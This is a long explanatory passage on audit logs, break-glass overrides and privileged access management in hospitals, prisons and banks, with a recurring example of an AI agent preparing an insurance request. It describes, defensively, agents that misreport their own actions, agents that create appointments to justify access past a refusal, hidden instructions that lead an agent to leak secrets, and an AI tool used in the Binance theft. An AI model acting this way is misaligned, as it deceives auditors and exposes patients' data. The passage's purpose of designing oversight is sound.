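A log with well-chosen fields can still omit whole categories of access. The Portuguese researchers note that systems log changes to data more often than views and searches. The FBI policy lists attempts to read files among the events an agency must log, but according to its commentary, an organization may choose not to log every file access in normal use because doing so burdens the system. Missing records of views are a serious gap for a hospital, where someone can harm a patient just by reading their chart.

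If a system logs only some views, an auditor may also wrongly conclude that a doctor did not read a report. One Portuguese IT manager used a log to find doctors who discharged emergency patients without looking at their radiology reports. In American malpractice cases, according to Tewfik and colleagues, lawyers can use the log to establish whether a clinician saw an important note immediately or hours later.

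Systems often don't log refused requests either. Suppose the agent from the insurance example asks for forty charts, and the chart system refuses all but the one its task requires. A log of only successful accesses would have one ordinary entry, and the auditor would miss the clearest sign that the agent had strayed from its task.

Logs may also fail to show whose records were in a bulk export. If a clerk runs a report on the diagnoses of 600 patients, the system may log a single event, "report run", and a later search for one of those patients won't find it. The European Union regulation lets a system make one entry for a "group of events", but the entry must still identify the people whose data the user accessed. The FBI policy requires certain entries to include the number of bytes sent, which would at least make a very large export stand out.

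Search tools can hide access as well. To speed up searches, a program copies text from many files into an index in advance, usually with a service account. Users' searches then draw on the index without opening the original files, so a file's log has an old entry for the service account and none for the user who read the text. AI assistants that answer questions about an organization's documents often work from an index. In 2025 Microsoft fixed a flaw in its 365 Copilot assistant that had left some file reads out of customers' logs.

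### When a patient asks who read the file

The European Court of Human Rights case *I v. Finland* (2008) concerned a nurse with HIV who was a patient at the hospital where she worked. She suspected that colleagues in the eye department knew of her diagnosis, and asked who had opened her records and when. *I v Finland*, from the London barristers' chambers 5RB, recounts that the hospital kept a note of only the last five accesses. *Data Security and Human Rights*, from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, adds that the register identified departments but not individuals. The nurse lost in the Finnish courts because she couldn't prove that anyone had looked improperly.

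SCL also points out that perhaps nobody had. The log held five entries and no names, so the hospital couldn't have cleared an innocent colleague either. The Strasbourg court considered it unfair to make the nurse prove a link between the hospital's poor controls and the spread of the information. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Right to Privacy Requires Strict Controls, Safeguards and Protection of Health Information* quotes the court's holding that she would have been "less disadvantaged" if the hospital had let only the staff treating her open her file, or had logged everyone who opened it. The court found that Finland had violated her right to respect for private life.

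The access log at the Haga hospital in The Hague showed that dozens of employees had opened a Dutch celebrity's record without needing to. The Dutch data protection authority fined the hospital €460,000 in 2019, which a court later reduced to €350,000. The authority's main criticisms were that the hospital checked its logs too rarely and didn't always make staff prove their identity in two ways, for example with a password and a pass.

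A weak login makes the log less reliable as evidence of who read a chart. If an account needs only a password, anyone who has watched a colleague type it can read charts under that colleague's name, and the log entry will look normal.

### Showing that nobody altered a log

An employee who has opened a chart they shouldn't have has a reason to change the log afterwards, and an administrator may be able to do so. In the Portuguese hospitals, only the ordinary operating system or database logins protected the logs, so administrators of those systems could probably have edited the entries.

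A *hash chain* makes such edits visible. It relies on a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short code of fixed length. If one character of the text changes, the code changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. Each entry e(i) in the log gets a code computed from that entry and the previous entry's code:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

The chain begins from an agreed starting value, h(0). Here is a log with three entries. The codes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

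| i | Entry | Stored code | Code after someone edits entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:10, nurse views chart 305 | 9c41 | 9c41 |
| 2 | 14:12, clerk views chart 305 | 2e7b | b80f |
| 3 | 14:15, doctor changes chart 305 | 71d6 | 04aa |

Suppose the clerk replaces "clerk" with "nurse" in entry 2 of the log. An auditor who recomputes the codes gets b80f for that entry, which doesn't match the stored 2e7b. If the clerk also replaces the stored code with b80f, the mismatch moves to entry 3.

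A careful clerk would recompute every code to the end, which would make the chain consistent. The auditor could then detect the change only by comparing the last code, 04aa, with a copy of the original last code, 71d6, kept elsewhere. The auditor would also need that copy if the clerk simply deleted entry 3, because the first two entries would still form a valid chain.

Checking one entry in a long chain is slow, because the auditor has to recompute the codes from that entry to the end. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining codes in pairs. With four entries, the system computes H(e1), H(e2), H(e3) and H(e4), combines the first two codes and the last two, then combines the two results into a single code called the root. To check that entry 3 is in the log, an auditor uses the entry, the code of entry 4 and the combined code of entries 1 and 2 to recompute the root, then compares the result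 with a trusted copy.

Each time the log doubles in size, the proof needs one more code, so the proof for a log of n entries needs about log₂ n codes. For 10,000 entries that is 14 codes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes, the figure Zhang reports for a working system. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, compared the two designs on a log of 80 million events. A hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that a randomly chosen event was in the log, while their tree needed 3 kilobytes.

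A similar short proof can show that today's log begins with an unaltered copy of yesterday's. The public logs of website security certificates already use Merkle trees this way. A hospital could use a Merkle tree to prove to a patient that the log contains an entry about her, without showing her entries about anyone else.

Write-once storage prevents anyone from altering or deleting a record for a set period, so staff have to correct mistakes by adding a new entry. US securities rules long required brokers to keep their electronic records in this form. Since amendments adopted in 2022, brokers may instead use a system that keeps a time-stamped history of every change, from which the original record can be recreated.

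Institutions can also give custody of the log to people who don't run the system it describes. The system immediately sends each entry to a separate server that its own administrators can't access. The reason, according to the FBI policy, is that privileged users who are being audited might switch off logging or change the records. But the policy still allows system and network administrators to manage the logging functions, so an agency could comply with it and leave the log under the control of the people with the most opportunity to alter it.

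### Entries that were false from the start

These protections apply only after an entry is written. A hash chain preserves an entry that was false from the start. If an event was never logged, the chain links the entry before it directly to the one after it, and every code is still correct.

The US Justice Department's inspector general described a case of this kind in a 2023 report on Jeffrey Epstein's death in a federal jail in Manhattan. Officers in Epstein's unit had to check the cells about every half hour and count the prisoners at set times. On the night of 9 August 2019 they made no rounds from about 10:40 p.m. until they found Epstein at about 6:30 the next morning. The count slips and round sheets still recorded the counts and rounds as done. The 2019 indictment of two of the officers alleged more than 75 false round entries.

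The officers who were supposed to make the rounds also filled in the forms, so the forms could contain only what the officers chose to write. The entries were false when they were written and nobody changed them later, so write-once storage would only have preserved them.

Investigators needed evidence that didn't come from the officers. A recording fault had disabled many of the jail's cameras, but one working camera covered much of the unit's common area, and its footage showed when staff had gone near the cells. To keep reliable records of rounds, a prison could have officers touch a reader at each cell. The reader would record the time, but not whether the officer looked inside.

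### Why an agent shouldn't write its own log

An AI agent that keeps its own log is in the same position as those officers. If the hospital tells the insurance agent to record every document it opens, the agent may leave out the psychiatric notes because it lost track of them, because a program crashed after the agent read them but before it recorded them, or because hidden instructions in a document told it to. It may also list a document it never opened. OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra could misreport its own actions. A hash chain would prove only that nobody had changed the log's entries after the agent wrote them, not that the entries were accurate.

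The enforcement point is a better place to write the log because every request has to pass through it, so the agent can't skip the entry. It also has most of the facts already. When the agent asks for a chart, the enforcement point has the account, the patient, the document and the time. It also decides whether to allow the request, so it can log refusals as easily as successes.

Zhang built a system on this principle. A small trusted program, the kernel, sits between the agent and whatever it acts on. The kernel checks each action against the agent's limits and records it in a Merkle tree. It is designed for an agent that may produce any output. This adds little work. A typical action takes under 1.3 milliseconds, and the kernel can handle about 400 a second.

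Some of the information in this log still comes from the agent. When an agent runs a program, it supplies the code that identifies the result, which the kernel copies into the entry. The agent also reports the size of the output. These fields show only what the agent reported, so an auditor would have to check them against something else. Zhang also acknowledges that anyone with full control of the computer could stop the kernel, change the stored entries and rebuild the tree. Here too, someone else needs to hold a copy of the root.

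The enforcement point should make a log entry before it releases the data, and add the outcome afterwards. If it waited until the end, a crash could leave no record that the agent had received a chart. The hospital also has to decide what happens when logging fails. The FBI policy requires the agency to alert the responsible staff within an hour and restart the logging, but doesn't require it to shut down the system in the meantime. This is sensible for human staff, since a doctor may need the chart immediately. An agent could open thousands of charts in an hour, and an insurance form can usually wait, so the hospital can block the agent until the log works again.

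This arrangement works only if the agent has no other access to the data. If it also holds a database password, or can use a search tool that has its own credentials, it can read the same notes without passing through the chart system's enforcement point. The enforcement point also cannot track the data after releasing them. It can record that the agent received the psychiatric notes at 14:10, but the insurer's portal has to record what the agent sent.

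The agent's account is still worth keeping in a separate file, as a statement by the agent, because it may be the only record of why the agent thought it needed a document. If the agent reports reading three documents and the chart system logged five, the auditor can ask about the other two.

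## Emergency overrides and stated reasons

Some systems ask users why they need a record, usually at the moment when they would otherwise refuse the request.

### Why hospitals would rather let people in

Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains that clinicians must be able to bypass access rules in an emergency because care is too unpredictable to fit strict rules. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian study of access to patient records, borrows Rostad's rule of thumb that most safety-critical systems, such as railway signals and nuclear plants, refuse access in doubtful cases, while health care allows it.

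A simple calculation shows the reasoning. Let p be the probability that a request is legitimate, L the harm from refusing a legitimate request, and M the harm from allowing an improper one. Refusing does pL of harm on average and allowing does (1 − p)M, so allowing is better when

p > M ÷ (L + M)

If locking out a doctor does nine times as much harm as an improper look at a chart, the hospital should allow any request that has more than a 10% chance of being legitimate. Nobody can measure these harms precisely. Requests also become less likely to be legitimate if curious staff learn that the system approves every request, and hospitals rely on later review to discourage them.

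Access can be too strict and too loose at the same time. Hystad cites a 2008 survey in which Andresen and Aasland questioned 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers. Missing access had kept 26.5% of them from doing some of their work, yet 17.6% admitted reading records at least once without a good professional reason. Later review can also work against patients, since 5.1% of respondents had at some point avoided reading something they should have read, because the log would show it.

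### Break-glass access, step by step

Break-glass access takes its name from the pane over a fire alarm. Suppose an unconscious patient arrives in an emergency department, and the doctor on duty has no permission to open the patient's chart. The override usually goes like this:

1. The chart system refuses the request and displays a warning that it records overrides and that someone will review them.
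2. The doctor types a reason or picks one from a list, and may have to enter a password again. The password guards against a passer-by using an unlocked screen.
3. The system opens part of the chart for a limited time. To see another part, the doctor has to repeat the override.
4. The system flags the log entry or writes it to a separate log.
5. A reviewer compares the reason with what was happening at the time, and questions the doctor if they don't match.

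Systems differ in which of these safeguards they include. Norway's code of conduct for the health sector requires hospitals to follow up every use of emergency access as an incident.

Hystad describes how this works in DIPS, the chart system from Norway's largest supplier to hospitals. DIPS opens a chart automatically in 16 situations, for example when the patient is on the user's ward or has an appointment there. If none applies, the user can choose between two overrides. "Blue light" is for emergencies and requires a typed reason. "Green light" is for legitimate needs that the rules don't cover, and the user picks a reason from a list. The standard list has 15, including a question from the patient's family, teaching, research and IT work. Each override has its own log.

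Administrators have emergency accounts as well, which can open a whole system rather than one chart.

### When staff override all the time

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital chart system. They concluded that overrides were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. They also judged it infeasible to search the logs for misuse, partly because the logs were so large and partly because users had given stock or uninformative reasons for overriding.

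Hystad gives figures from Rostad's research on eight hospitals in central Norway. In one month, staff used the general override, the equivalent of green light, 54,096 times, which was 17% of all record views. They used the emergency override 67 times. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) reports Norwegian data in which about 45% of users had overridden the controls, on about half of 100,000 records. The two sets of figures probably come from the same logs, since 54,096 is about half of 100,000. If so, 54,096 is the number of records that staff opened by override, and they may have used the override more often than that.

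On either reading, break-glass access in the strict sense was rare. The problem was the everyday override, which staff used about 800 times for each emergency override. At two minutes each, reviewing one month's log of 54,096 overrides would take about 1,800 hours, or about eleven people working full time. Reviewing the 67 emergency overrides would take a little over two hours.

Stated reasons become less useful when staff have to give them all day. At Rikshospitalet in Oslo, overrides accounted for about 15% of the documents that staff opened, according to a 2008 project by Engum that Hystad cites. Among the staff who overrode most often, a third didn't consciously choose a reason from the list. Of the 17 heavy users interviewed for the project, about half found overriding irritating and the other half said that you get used to it. When an auditor finds "request from the patient's family"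 in such a log, the employee may simply have picked the first option on the list.

A hospital can reduce overrides by giving staff more access, but this can make oversight worse. After Sørlandet hospital introduced a new access model in 2012, staff complained that overriding was cumbersome. The hospital then granted broader access than it had originally wanted. Staff no longer had to override as often, but the hospital also stopped getting a stated reason and a flag for accesses that had previously required an override.

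Rostad and Edsberg made better use of the reasons that did contain information by working out from them what access people needed in their ordinary jobs. For instance, if nurses keep overriding to read about patients about to transfer to their ward, an administrator can give them access to those charts when someone books the transfer. The remaining overrides should then be few enough for someone to read.

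### Taking a drug before the pharmacist has checked it

Automated drug cabinets also have an override. Normally a pharmacist checks the order before the cabinet releases the drug, but an override lets the nurse take it without waiting for the check. Jung, Walsh and colleagues (2025) reviewed 54 papers on these cabinets in *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* and found that unnecessary overrides were a recurring concern.

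The best figure in the review comes from a US emergency department, where Paterson and colleagues judged the override unnecessary for about 27% of overridden drugs. They compared when the pharmacist approved each order with when the patient received the drug, rather than relying on stated reasons. If the approval came first, the override had saved no time. This test is a little unfair to the nurses, who couldn't have known how quickly the pharmacist would respond. It also doesn't show that the other 73% were urgent, because a nurse who overrides from habit will often give the drug before the pharmacist approves the order.

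In one well-known case, a nurse looking for Versed, a sedative, used the override and took out vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles, including those used for breathing. The patient died. Both names begin with "ve", and the remedies in the review include making staff type five letters of a drug's name and keeping paralyzing drugs out of the cabinets.

Rhodes and colleagues suggested a third remedy, in which the nurse selects the medical reason for the override and the cabinet grants access based on that reason. A nurse who selected "anxiety before a scan" could then take a sedative but not vecuronium. The nurse might still select a false reason, but it would open only the drugs that match it. In most chart systems, by contrast, every reason on the list opens the same chart.

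Nurses also override because of queues at the cabinet, unclear rules and habit. Jung and colleagues recommend that pharmacists regularly review override reports and share them with nursing staff. Reviews can also loosen limits. In another study by Rhodes and colleagues, pharmacists reviewed their hospital's override settings and raised the number of drugs approved for override from 80 to 106.

### Does a prison have to log the reason?

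EU Directive 2016/680 covers personal data held by police forces, prosecutors and prisons. Its Article 25 requires logs that make it possible to establish the justification, date and time of each consultation or disclosure and, as far as possible, who was responsible. Countries could extend the compliance deadline for systems set up before May 2016 to May 2023, or in exceptional cases to May 2026, but these extensions have now run out.

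Article 25 doesn't explicitly require users to type a reason. A case number might be enough, and the directive's preamble suggests that the user's identity may be enough to establish the justification. Relying on identity is reasonable when a release clerk opens the file of a prisoner due out on Friday, but not when an AI agent uses one service account to handle release dates, medical transfers and complaints on the same afternoon. The account's name doesn't show which task the agent was doing.

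The United Kingdom copied the rule into its own law in 2018 and dropped the requirement to record a justification in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The logs must still show the date, the time and, as far as possible, the person. The government argued that someone who misuses a database is unlikely to record an honest reason, so the entry is little use to investigators. It also argued that automated systems can't record a justification unless someone enters it by hand, and estimated that the change would save about 1.5 million hours of police time a year. Opponents in the House of Lords wanted to keep the requirement as a check on officers who look people up for private reasons.

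A stated reason can help an investigator even if, as the government rightly said, a dishonest officer will lie. An officer who has to give a reason when opening a file commits to a story before knowing what evidence will turn up. If the officer entered "burglary inquiry" and no such inquiry existed, the false entry is evidence of intent. Without a recorded reason, the officer can make up an explanation months later, after seeing what the investigators have. The record also helps honest officers, since few people can remember why they opened a particular file eight months earlier.

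The Norwegian logs are better support for the government's case than its point about liars. If a system demands a reason for every access, most users will enter whatever lets them continue. The government's claim about automated systems is weaker. A program can't determine an officer's motive, but it can record the number of the case the officer has open, and an investigator can look up that case.

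### Claiming to treat a patient

Hospitals in the United States can request records from one another through health information exchanges. Each request contains a code for its purpose, and the rules of the main exchanges generally oblige members to answer when the code is "treatment". Software often handles the whole process. The hospital that sends the record can accurately log the stated purpose without knowing whether it is true.

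In 2026 the chart system company Epic and several health care providers sued Health Gorilla and other companies. Health Gorilla connects organizations to these exchanges. The plaintiffs allege that some organizations requesting records claimed to be treating patients when they wanted the records for other purposes. Health Gorilla has denied wrongdoing.

Whether or not the allegations are true, the design makes false claims hard to detect. The organization making the request holds the evidence that somebody is treating the patient, such as an appointment or a prescription, and it also has a motive to lie. More detailed codes wouldn't help, because the sending hospital would need proof from a third party, or at least a reference to an appointment that it could ask about.

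### Reasons that somebody else can confirm

According to *Nationwide citizen access to their health data*, Denmark looks for signs of a treatment relationship after a record has been opened, using hospital admissions, payments to general practitioners and a national database of referrals. If a GP or specialist opened the record and the check finds no such relationship, the patient gets a letter. The doctor doesn't have to type anything, and the evidence comes from records that other people made for other purposes. Denmark finds a small number of abuses each year, a few of them serious enough to lead to a sentence.

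Norway's standard for chart systems ties access to a reason recorded in advance. In an example Hystad reproduces, a surgeon decides that a patient should return for a check-up in a year and registers the decision in the chart, along with the information the check-up will require. A year later, a different doctor opens the chart for the check-up, and the system records the link between this access and the surgeon's decision. An auditor can see who made the decision, when, and what it covered.

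Patients can do some of the checking themselves. Helsenorge's *How health data about you is shared*, from Norway's public health portal, describes a usage log in which patients can see the reason for each access. A patient who sees "outpatient visit" logged on a date when she was abroad has found a discrepancy that a hospital reviewer would probably have missed, but she is less able to judge an entry such as "quality control".

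These methods also produce false alarms. For example, a doctor may ask a colleague for advice in a corridor without recording a referral. Refusing every access that lacks a link would be a mistake, but a reviewer can start with those accesses and ignore most of the rest. Fabbri and LeFevre note that having to enter reasons is a large burden on users, which is one argument for inferring the reasons from other records where possible.

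### When an agent meets a refusal

The agent in the earlier example, which is preparing an insurance request for an arthritis drug, asks for the patient's psychiatric notes. The chart system refuses, then displays the usual box for entering a reason. The agent enters, "Insurer requires history of depression before approving this drug."

This is a better reason than most people would write, and it might be correct, since at least one drug for a form of arthritis carries a warning about depression. But a language model can produce a sentence like this for almost any document, relevant or not, and the sentence is only the agent's own account of its purpose. A reviewer would have to read the insurer's criteria to check it. If the hospital is going to rely on those criteria, the agent should link to them instead of writing a long explanation.

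Reviewers also lose a clue when the user is an agent. A nurse who types "xx" in the box shows that the reason needs a second look, but an agent is likely to fill in the box properly every time. The warning screen works on staff because they could lose their jobs, and there is little reason to expect it to deter an agent.

An auditor can get more from some kinds of reason than from others:

| Reason in the log | What an auditor can check |
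|---|---|
| Text written by the agent | Whether it is plausible |
| Option the agent picked from a list | Whether it fits the agent's task |
| Appointment or ticket the agent created | That the agent created it |
| Order a doctor made before the request | Who made it, when, for which patient and for what purpose |

The third row is easy to overlook. Some hospital agents already schedule appointments, so an agent could create the appointment that justifies its access, perhaps only to get past an error message. The system should accept a record as justification only if another party created it before the agent asked for access. A second agent working for the first should not count as another party. Even a genuine order may justify less access than the agent requests. An order for an arthritis drug justifies opening the patient's chart but not, by itself, reading ten-year-old psychiatric notes.

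Hospitals also need to decide whether an agent should be able to override access controls at all. Many may have allowed this by accident, since an agent that works under a doctor's login can use the doctor's break-glass button unless someone removes it.

The earlier calculation suggests removing it, because delaying an insurance form usually does little harm. If exposing the notes would do nine times as much harm as a day's delay, the system should refuse the request unless it is more than 90% likely to be legitimate. A reason the agent wrote for itself isn't enough evidence of that.

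An agent that is refused access should stop and pass the request to a clinician who already has the right to override. The clinician can then refuse the request or approve it under their own name. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) describes a design that would suit this step, although it is meant for opening records in emergencies when the patient hasn't given explicit consent. An approved override becomes a signed token that specifies which records the system may disclose and for how long, and a separate controller enforces it. A doctor could approve access to one document for ten minutes, and the agent could not extend that access to the whole chart.

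If the agent sends forty such requests a day, the doctor will soon approve them as automatically as the heavy users at Rikshospitalet picked their reasons. The hospital should therefore count the refusals. A large number means either that the agent lacks a permission it needs or that it keeps straying from its task, and an administrator can read a sample to find out which.

Some agents will do urgent work, such as putting together a medical history for a resuscitation team. The hospital can avoid giving these agents an override by widening their access when staff register the patient as an emergency arrival and narrowing it when the patient leaves the department. The access then depends on an event that the agent didn't create and that an auditor can confirm with the people who were in the room.

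## Controlling administrator-level access

A chart system's permissions, logs and overrides apply to the people who use it. The people who maintain it can often reach the same data without going through the chart system, as a database administrator does by reading the tables directly, and some can also edit the log. Whoever runs the backups can copy the whole database and leave a single log entry, "backup completed".

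Service accounts can have a similar reach. A nightly job that copies laboratory results has to be able to write to every patient's chart, and it runs when nobody is there to type a password or confirm a login on a phone. The job's secret, the password or key that proves its identity, therefore has to be stored where the program can read it, often in a settings file that a dozen people have opened over the years.

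Waltermire, Conroy and colleagues (2018) write in *Privileged Account Management for the Financial Services Sector*, a guide for banks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that administrator-level accounts rarely get direct oversight. They repeat an estimate that misuse of privileges contributes to as many as 80% of data breaches. That figure is probably weak evidence about causes, because an intruder who gets far into any network tends to pick up an administrator's login on the way. The guide never got past a draft, and NIST had stopped developing it by July 2022. It is still useful because the team built three working systems in a laboratory and described how each one handled a login.

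### One repair, from request to withdrawal

Suppose a database administrator at the fictional hospital has to repair a damaged table in the chart database at 2 a.m. on a Tuesday. Under privileged access management (PAM), the administrator has no standing right to do this. A full PAM cycle has eight steps:

1. Discovery. Well before that night, a scanner searches the hospital's systems for administrator-level accounts and service accounts. It produces a dated inventory, in which an auditor can look for accounts that have no owner.
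2. Storage. The PAM system keeps the accounts' passwords in an encrypted store called a vault, so the administrator doesn't need to know them. The vault logs each release of a secret.
3. Request and approval. The administrator logs in under their own name, enters a code from their phone, and asks for access to one database, giving the number of the repair ticket. A manager or an automatic rule approves the request. The system keeps the names, the reason and the times.
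4. Just-in-time grant. The system grants the permission for two hours and logs when it starts and ends. An auditor needs those times to work out the account's effective permissions that night.
5. Brokered session. The administrator connects through the PAM server, which fills in the password. The server's log ties a named person to the shared account that the database sees.
6. Recording. The server saves the administrator's commands, and sometimes a video of the screen, so an auditor can see how the administrator made the repair.
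7. Password rotation. After the session, the system changes the password and logs the date. Any copy of the old one stops working.
8. Withdrawal. The permission ends at 4 a.m., or earlier if the administrator has finished. An auditor can compare the withdrawal entry with the database's own list of permissions.

Real systems often omit some of this. Of the three systems in NIST's laboratory, one changed the password after each session and another didn't. The third temporarily raised the permissions of the user's own account, and the user then connected directly to the target system. This avoids a shared account, but the only record of what the user did is then the target's own log, which its administrators may be able to change. Session recording was optional in all three systems.

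The cycle also misses any login that doesn't go through it. An auditor can find these by comparing the database's list of administrator logins with the list of PAM sessions. A login with no matching session bypassed PAM, perhaps through an account the scanner never found.

### How much a two-hour grant reduces the risk

Exposure time is the share of a period during which a permission is usable:

exposure = hours the permission is live ÷ hours in the period

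A standing right is active for all 168 hours of the week, so its exposure is 100%. With one two-hour grant a week, exposure is 2 ÷ 168, or about 1.2%, and with ten such grants it is about 12%.

The 1.2% is the chance that an intruder who tries a stolen login at a random moment finds the permission active. An intruder who controls the administrator's computer can instead wait for the next grant. They can also use the two hours to create a second account with permanent rights, which is one reason to keep scanning for privileged accounts. Waltermire and colleagues describe discovery tools that detect a new privileged account immediately after someone creates it.

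Exposure time also ignores speed. Here is the same permission in three sets of hands, with illustrative rates:

| Who has the permission | Time in use | Charts opened | Most charts they could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person with a standing right | 40 working hours | One a minute | 2,400 |
| An agent with a two-hour grant | 2 hours | Five a second | 36,000 |
| The same agent, with a limit of 20 charts | 2 hours | Five a second | 20 |

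The agent has access for only 1.2% as long as a person with a standing right, but in that time it could read fifteen times as many charts as the person could in a working week. Even a ten-minute grant would let it read 3,000 charts. For software, limiting how many records it can read matters more than limiting how long it has access.

### Shared passwords and secrets that never change

Waltermire and colleagues give an invented example in which several administrators share one password and one of them makes a mistake in the company's directory of accounts. The log correctly attributes the change to the administrator account but doesn't show who was using it, so the manager has to interview everyone who knew the password. In another of their examples, a marketing manager posts a damaging message from the company's Twitter account, relying on the fact that at least four colleagues have used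 the same password. The shared login makes the culprit harder to identify and puts those innocent colleagues under suspicion.

Separate logins don't help much if everyone keeps administrator-level access all the time. In Florida's prison department, for example, 25 programmers could change live offender records, which determine release dates. A programmer who has to fix a fault could instead get two hours' access to the live system, tied to a ticket.

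Unlike a shared administrator account, a service account belongs to a program everyone can identify, but nobody dares change its password. The laboratory job's password may be stored in four places, and if someone updates only three, results stop reaching the charts overnight. So the password stays the same for years, and employees who leave still have a copy that works after their own accounts are closed.

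The usual remedy is for the program to fetch the current secret from the vault each time it runs, so that rotation no longer breaks it. But the program then has to prove its identity to the vault, which seems to require another secret. Surapani and colleagues call this the bootstrap paradox. They propose separating a program's basic identity, which shows only which program is running, from its authority to act, which the system issues after checking the particular request. Someone who steals the basic identity can then ask for access but doesn't automatically have any.

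Rotating credentials can't make up for excessive permissions. In 2019 an intruder used the credentials of firewall software at Capital One, a US bank, to copy data on about 100 million Americans, mostly credit card applicants. Cloud credentials of that kind expire within hours and renew automatically, but an intruder who can pose as the software gets the new ones too. A firewall has little need to read credit card applications, and without that permission the stolen credentials would have been much less useful. The bank's federal regulator fined it $80 million in 2020 over how it had assessed and managed the risks of moving to the cloud.

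### The management tool as a target

An institution that manages all its administrator-level access through one product gives intruders a reason to attack that product. In December 2024 the Treasury Department (2024) told the US Senate that an intruder had obtained a key that one of its suppliers, BeyondTrust, used to secure a cloud service for giving Treasury staff remote technical support. The intruder used the key to override the service's security, reach some employees' workstations and open unclassified documents on them. The department attributed the intrusion to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

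BeyondTrust, which TechTarget (2024) describes as a privileged access management vendor, reported suspicious activity affecting a limited number of customers. The case shows a gap in access reviews. The stolen key belonged to the supplier, so even a careful review of the Treasury's own accounts wouldn't have listed it. The department learned of the theft when BeyondTrust told it. The product was for remote support, so the case isn't evidence that password vaults are easy to break into.

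By the time of the letter, the service was offline and the department had no evidence that the intruder still had access to its information. The department also said that its access to detailed logs had helped the response. A hospital or bank that relies on an outside supplier for administrator-level access should keep its own record of what the supplier's tool does on its machines, because an intruder may control the supplier's record.

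### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denies this. The sequence of events comes from Binance's own incident report, which Constantin (2026) summarizes in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*.

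The intruders first got into an engineer's computer in June. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the intruders had already learned the engineer's role and colleagues. They later tricked a second engineer with a fake job interview. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. They waited nine days, then used stolen credentials to attack the service that signs payments. Within four minutes they had taken 233 million units of one currency from five wallets, and they went on to others.

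The exchange's first statement, Binance's *Security Incident Update*, reported no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. A private key is the secret that authorizes payments from a wallet, and the thieves apparently never needed to see one. They submitted withdrawals to a service that could sign them. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains that exchanges set up wallets this way to pay customers without a person approving each payment, and that the main wallet in this case had made 18.9 million outgoing transactions. Similarly, a password vault prevents people from copying a secret, but an intruder who controls an authorized computer can still use the secret.

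Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the AI tool was the only new element in the Binance hack (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). The rest relied on familiar weaknesses, including reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. Segal called it the first large, publicly documented incident to raise the question of what attackers can do with a victim's own AI.

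That description seems right, but the tool is also a familiar problem for auditors. If an intruder can use a program to get from one engineer's computer to two others, the program has administrator-level access, even if its owners think of it as an assistant. It should be in the PAM inventory, with an owner, a list of what it can reach and its own session records. Those records should be stored on a separate system, because the attackers destroyed traces as they went, according to Binance's chief executive.

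Segal also noted that an employee who has been deceived in a job interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to looking for another job. Segal had no information that this happened at Binance. But a company can't withdraw stolen credentials until it learns of the theft, which could be three weeks later if the employee keeps quiet. Segal's remedy requires little more than a promise from the company, made in advance, not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake.

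### Credentials for an agent

The PAM cycle suits agents well if software can complete it in seconds. When the hospital's agent needs to read a chart to prepare a request to an insurer for an arthritis drug, its AI model produces only the text of a tool call. A separate program, the credential broker, checks the call, attaches the secret and forwards the call. This keeps the secret out of the text the model works from. Otherwise, the secret could end up in the model's answer or in a saved conversation, and a document with hidden instructions might cause the model to send it elsewhere.

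After Binance, it should be clear that hiding the secret is only half of the broker's job. The broker also has to refuse calls that don't belong to the task. It can do this if the agent has a new token for each task. A token is a signed piece of data that the agent's requests carry as proof of what they may do. For this task, the token could allow the agent to:

- read one patient's chart, except the psychiatric notes
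- open at most 20 documents, at no more than one a second
- send one request to that patient's insurer
- work for 15 minutes or until the request has gone, whichever comes first

It would not allow the agent to pass any of this on to other agents. The limit of 20 restricts the agent most, since 15 minutes at one document a second would otherwise allow 900.

Surapani and colleagues point out that ordinary tokens can't express much of this. A typical token grants a permission such as "read files" without specifying the task, the recipients or the number of calls. Newer extensions can describe a single transaction in more detail, but systems don't yet share a vocabulary for describing a task's purpose. For now, a hospital would probably have to keep the detailed limits in its own broker, and the insurer's portal wouldn't be able to interpret them.

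Cancelling an agent's access token may not stop the agent immediately. Many systems check only a token's signature and expiry time, without contacting the issuer, so a token the hospital has cancelled keeps working until it expires. An agent making five calls a second could make 1,500 more in five minutes. Checking every call with the issuer makes withdrawal almost immediate, but stops all work if the issuer's server fails. An insurance form can wait for a server to restart, so this agent's calls should be checked every time.

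Hospitals will also need to withdraw agents' access for reasons that rarely apply to staff. The reasons Surapani and colleagues list include a change to the agent's model or instructions, the removal of a tool, an unusual pattern of calls, and signs that someone has planted instructions in what the agent reads. They recommend keeping the record of a suspended or retired agent, because an auditor may need it long after the agent has stopped working.

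A hospital with many AI agents needs a limit on what they can do in total, as well as a limit on each one. If 300 agents can each open 20 charts, together they can open 6,000. Similarly, a bank needs a limit on how much money can leave its accounts in, say, ten minutes. Such a limit caps the loss even when every request has valid credentials, though it will sometimes delay honest customers, particularly when many want their money at once. A limit is useless if the people or agents it restrains can change it, so permission to raise it is itself administrator-level access.

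### When people can no longer approve each grant

A duty manager can read ten requests a night from human administrators. Suppose the hospital also has 200 agents that each do 40 tasks a day, and each task needs its own token. The agents would make 8,000 requests a day. At two minutes each, approving them would take 267 hours, or 33 people working eight-hour shifts. One full-time approver could keep up with six agents. Spending five seconds on each request would be faster, but that isn't long enough to compare a request with the doctor's order behind it.

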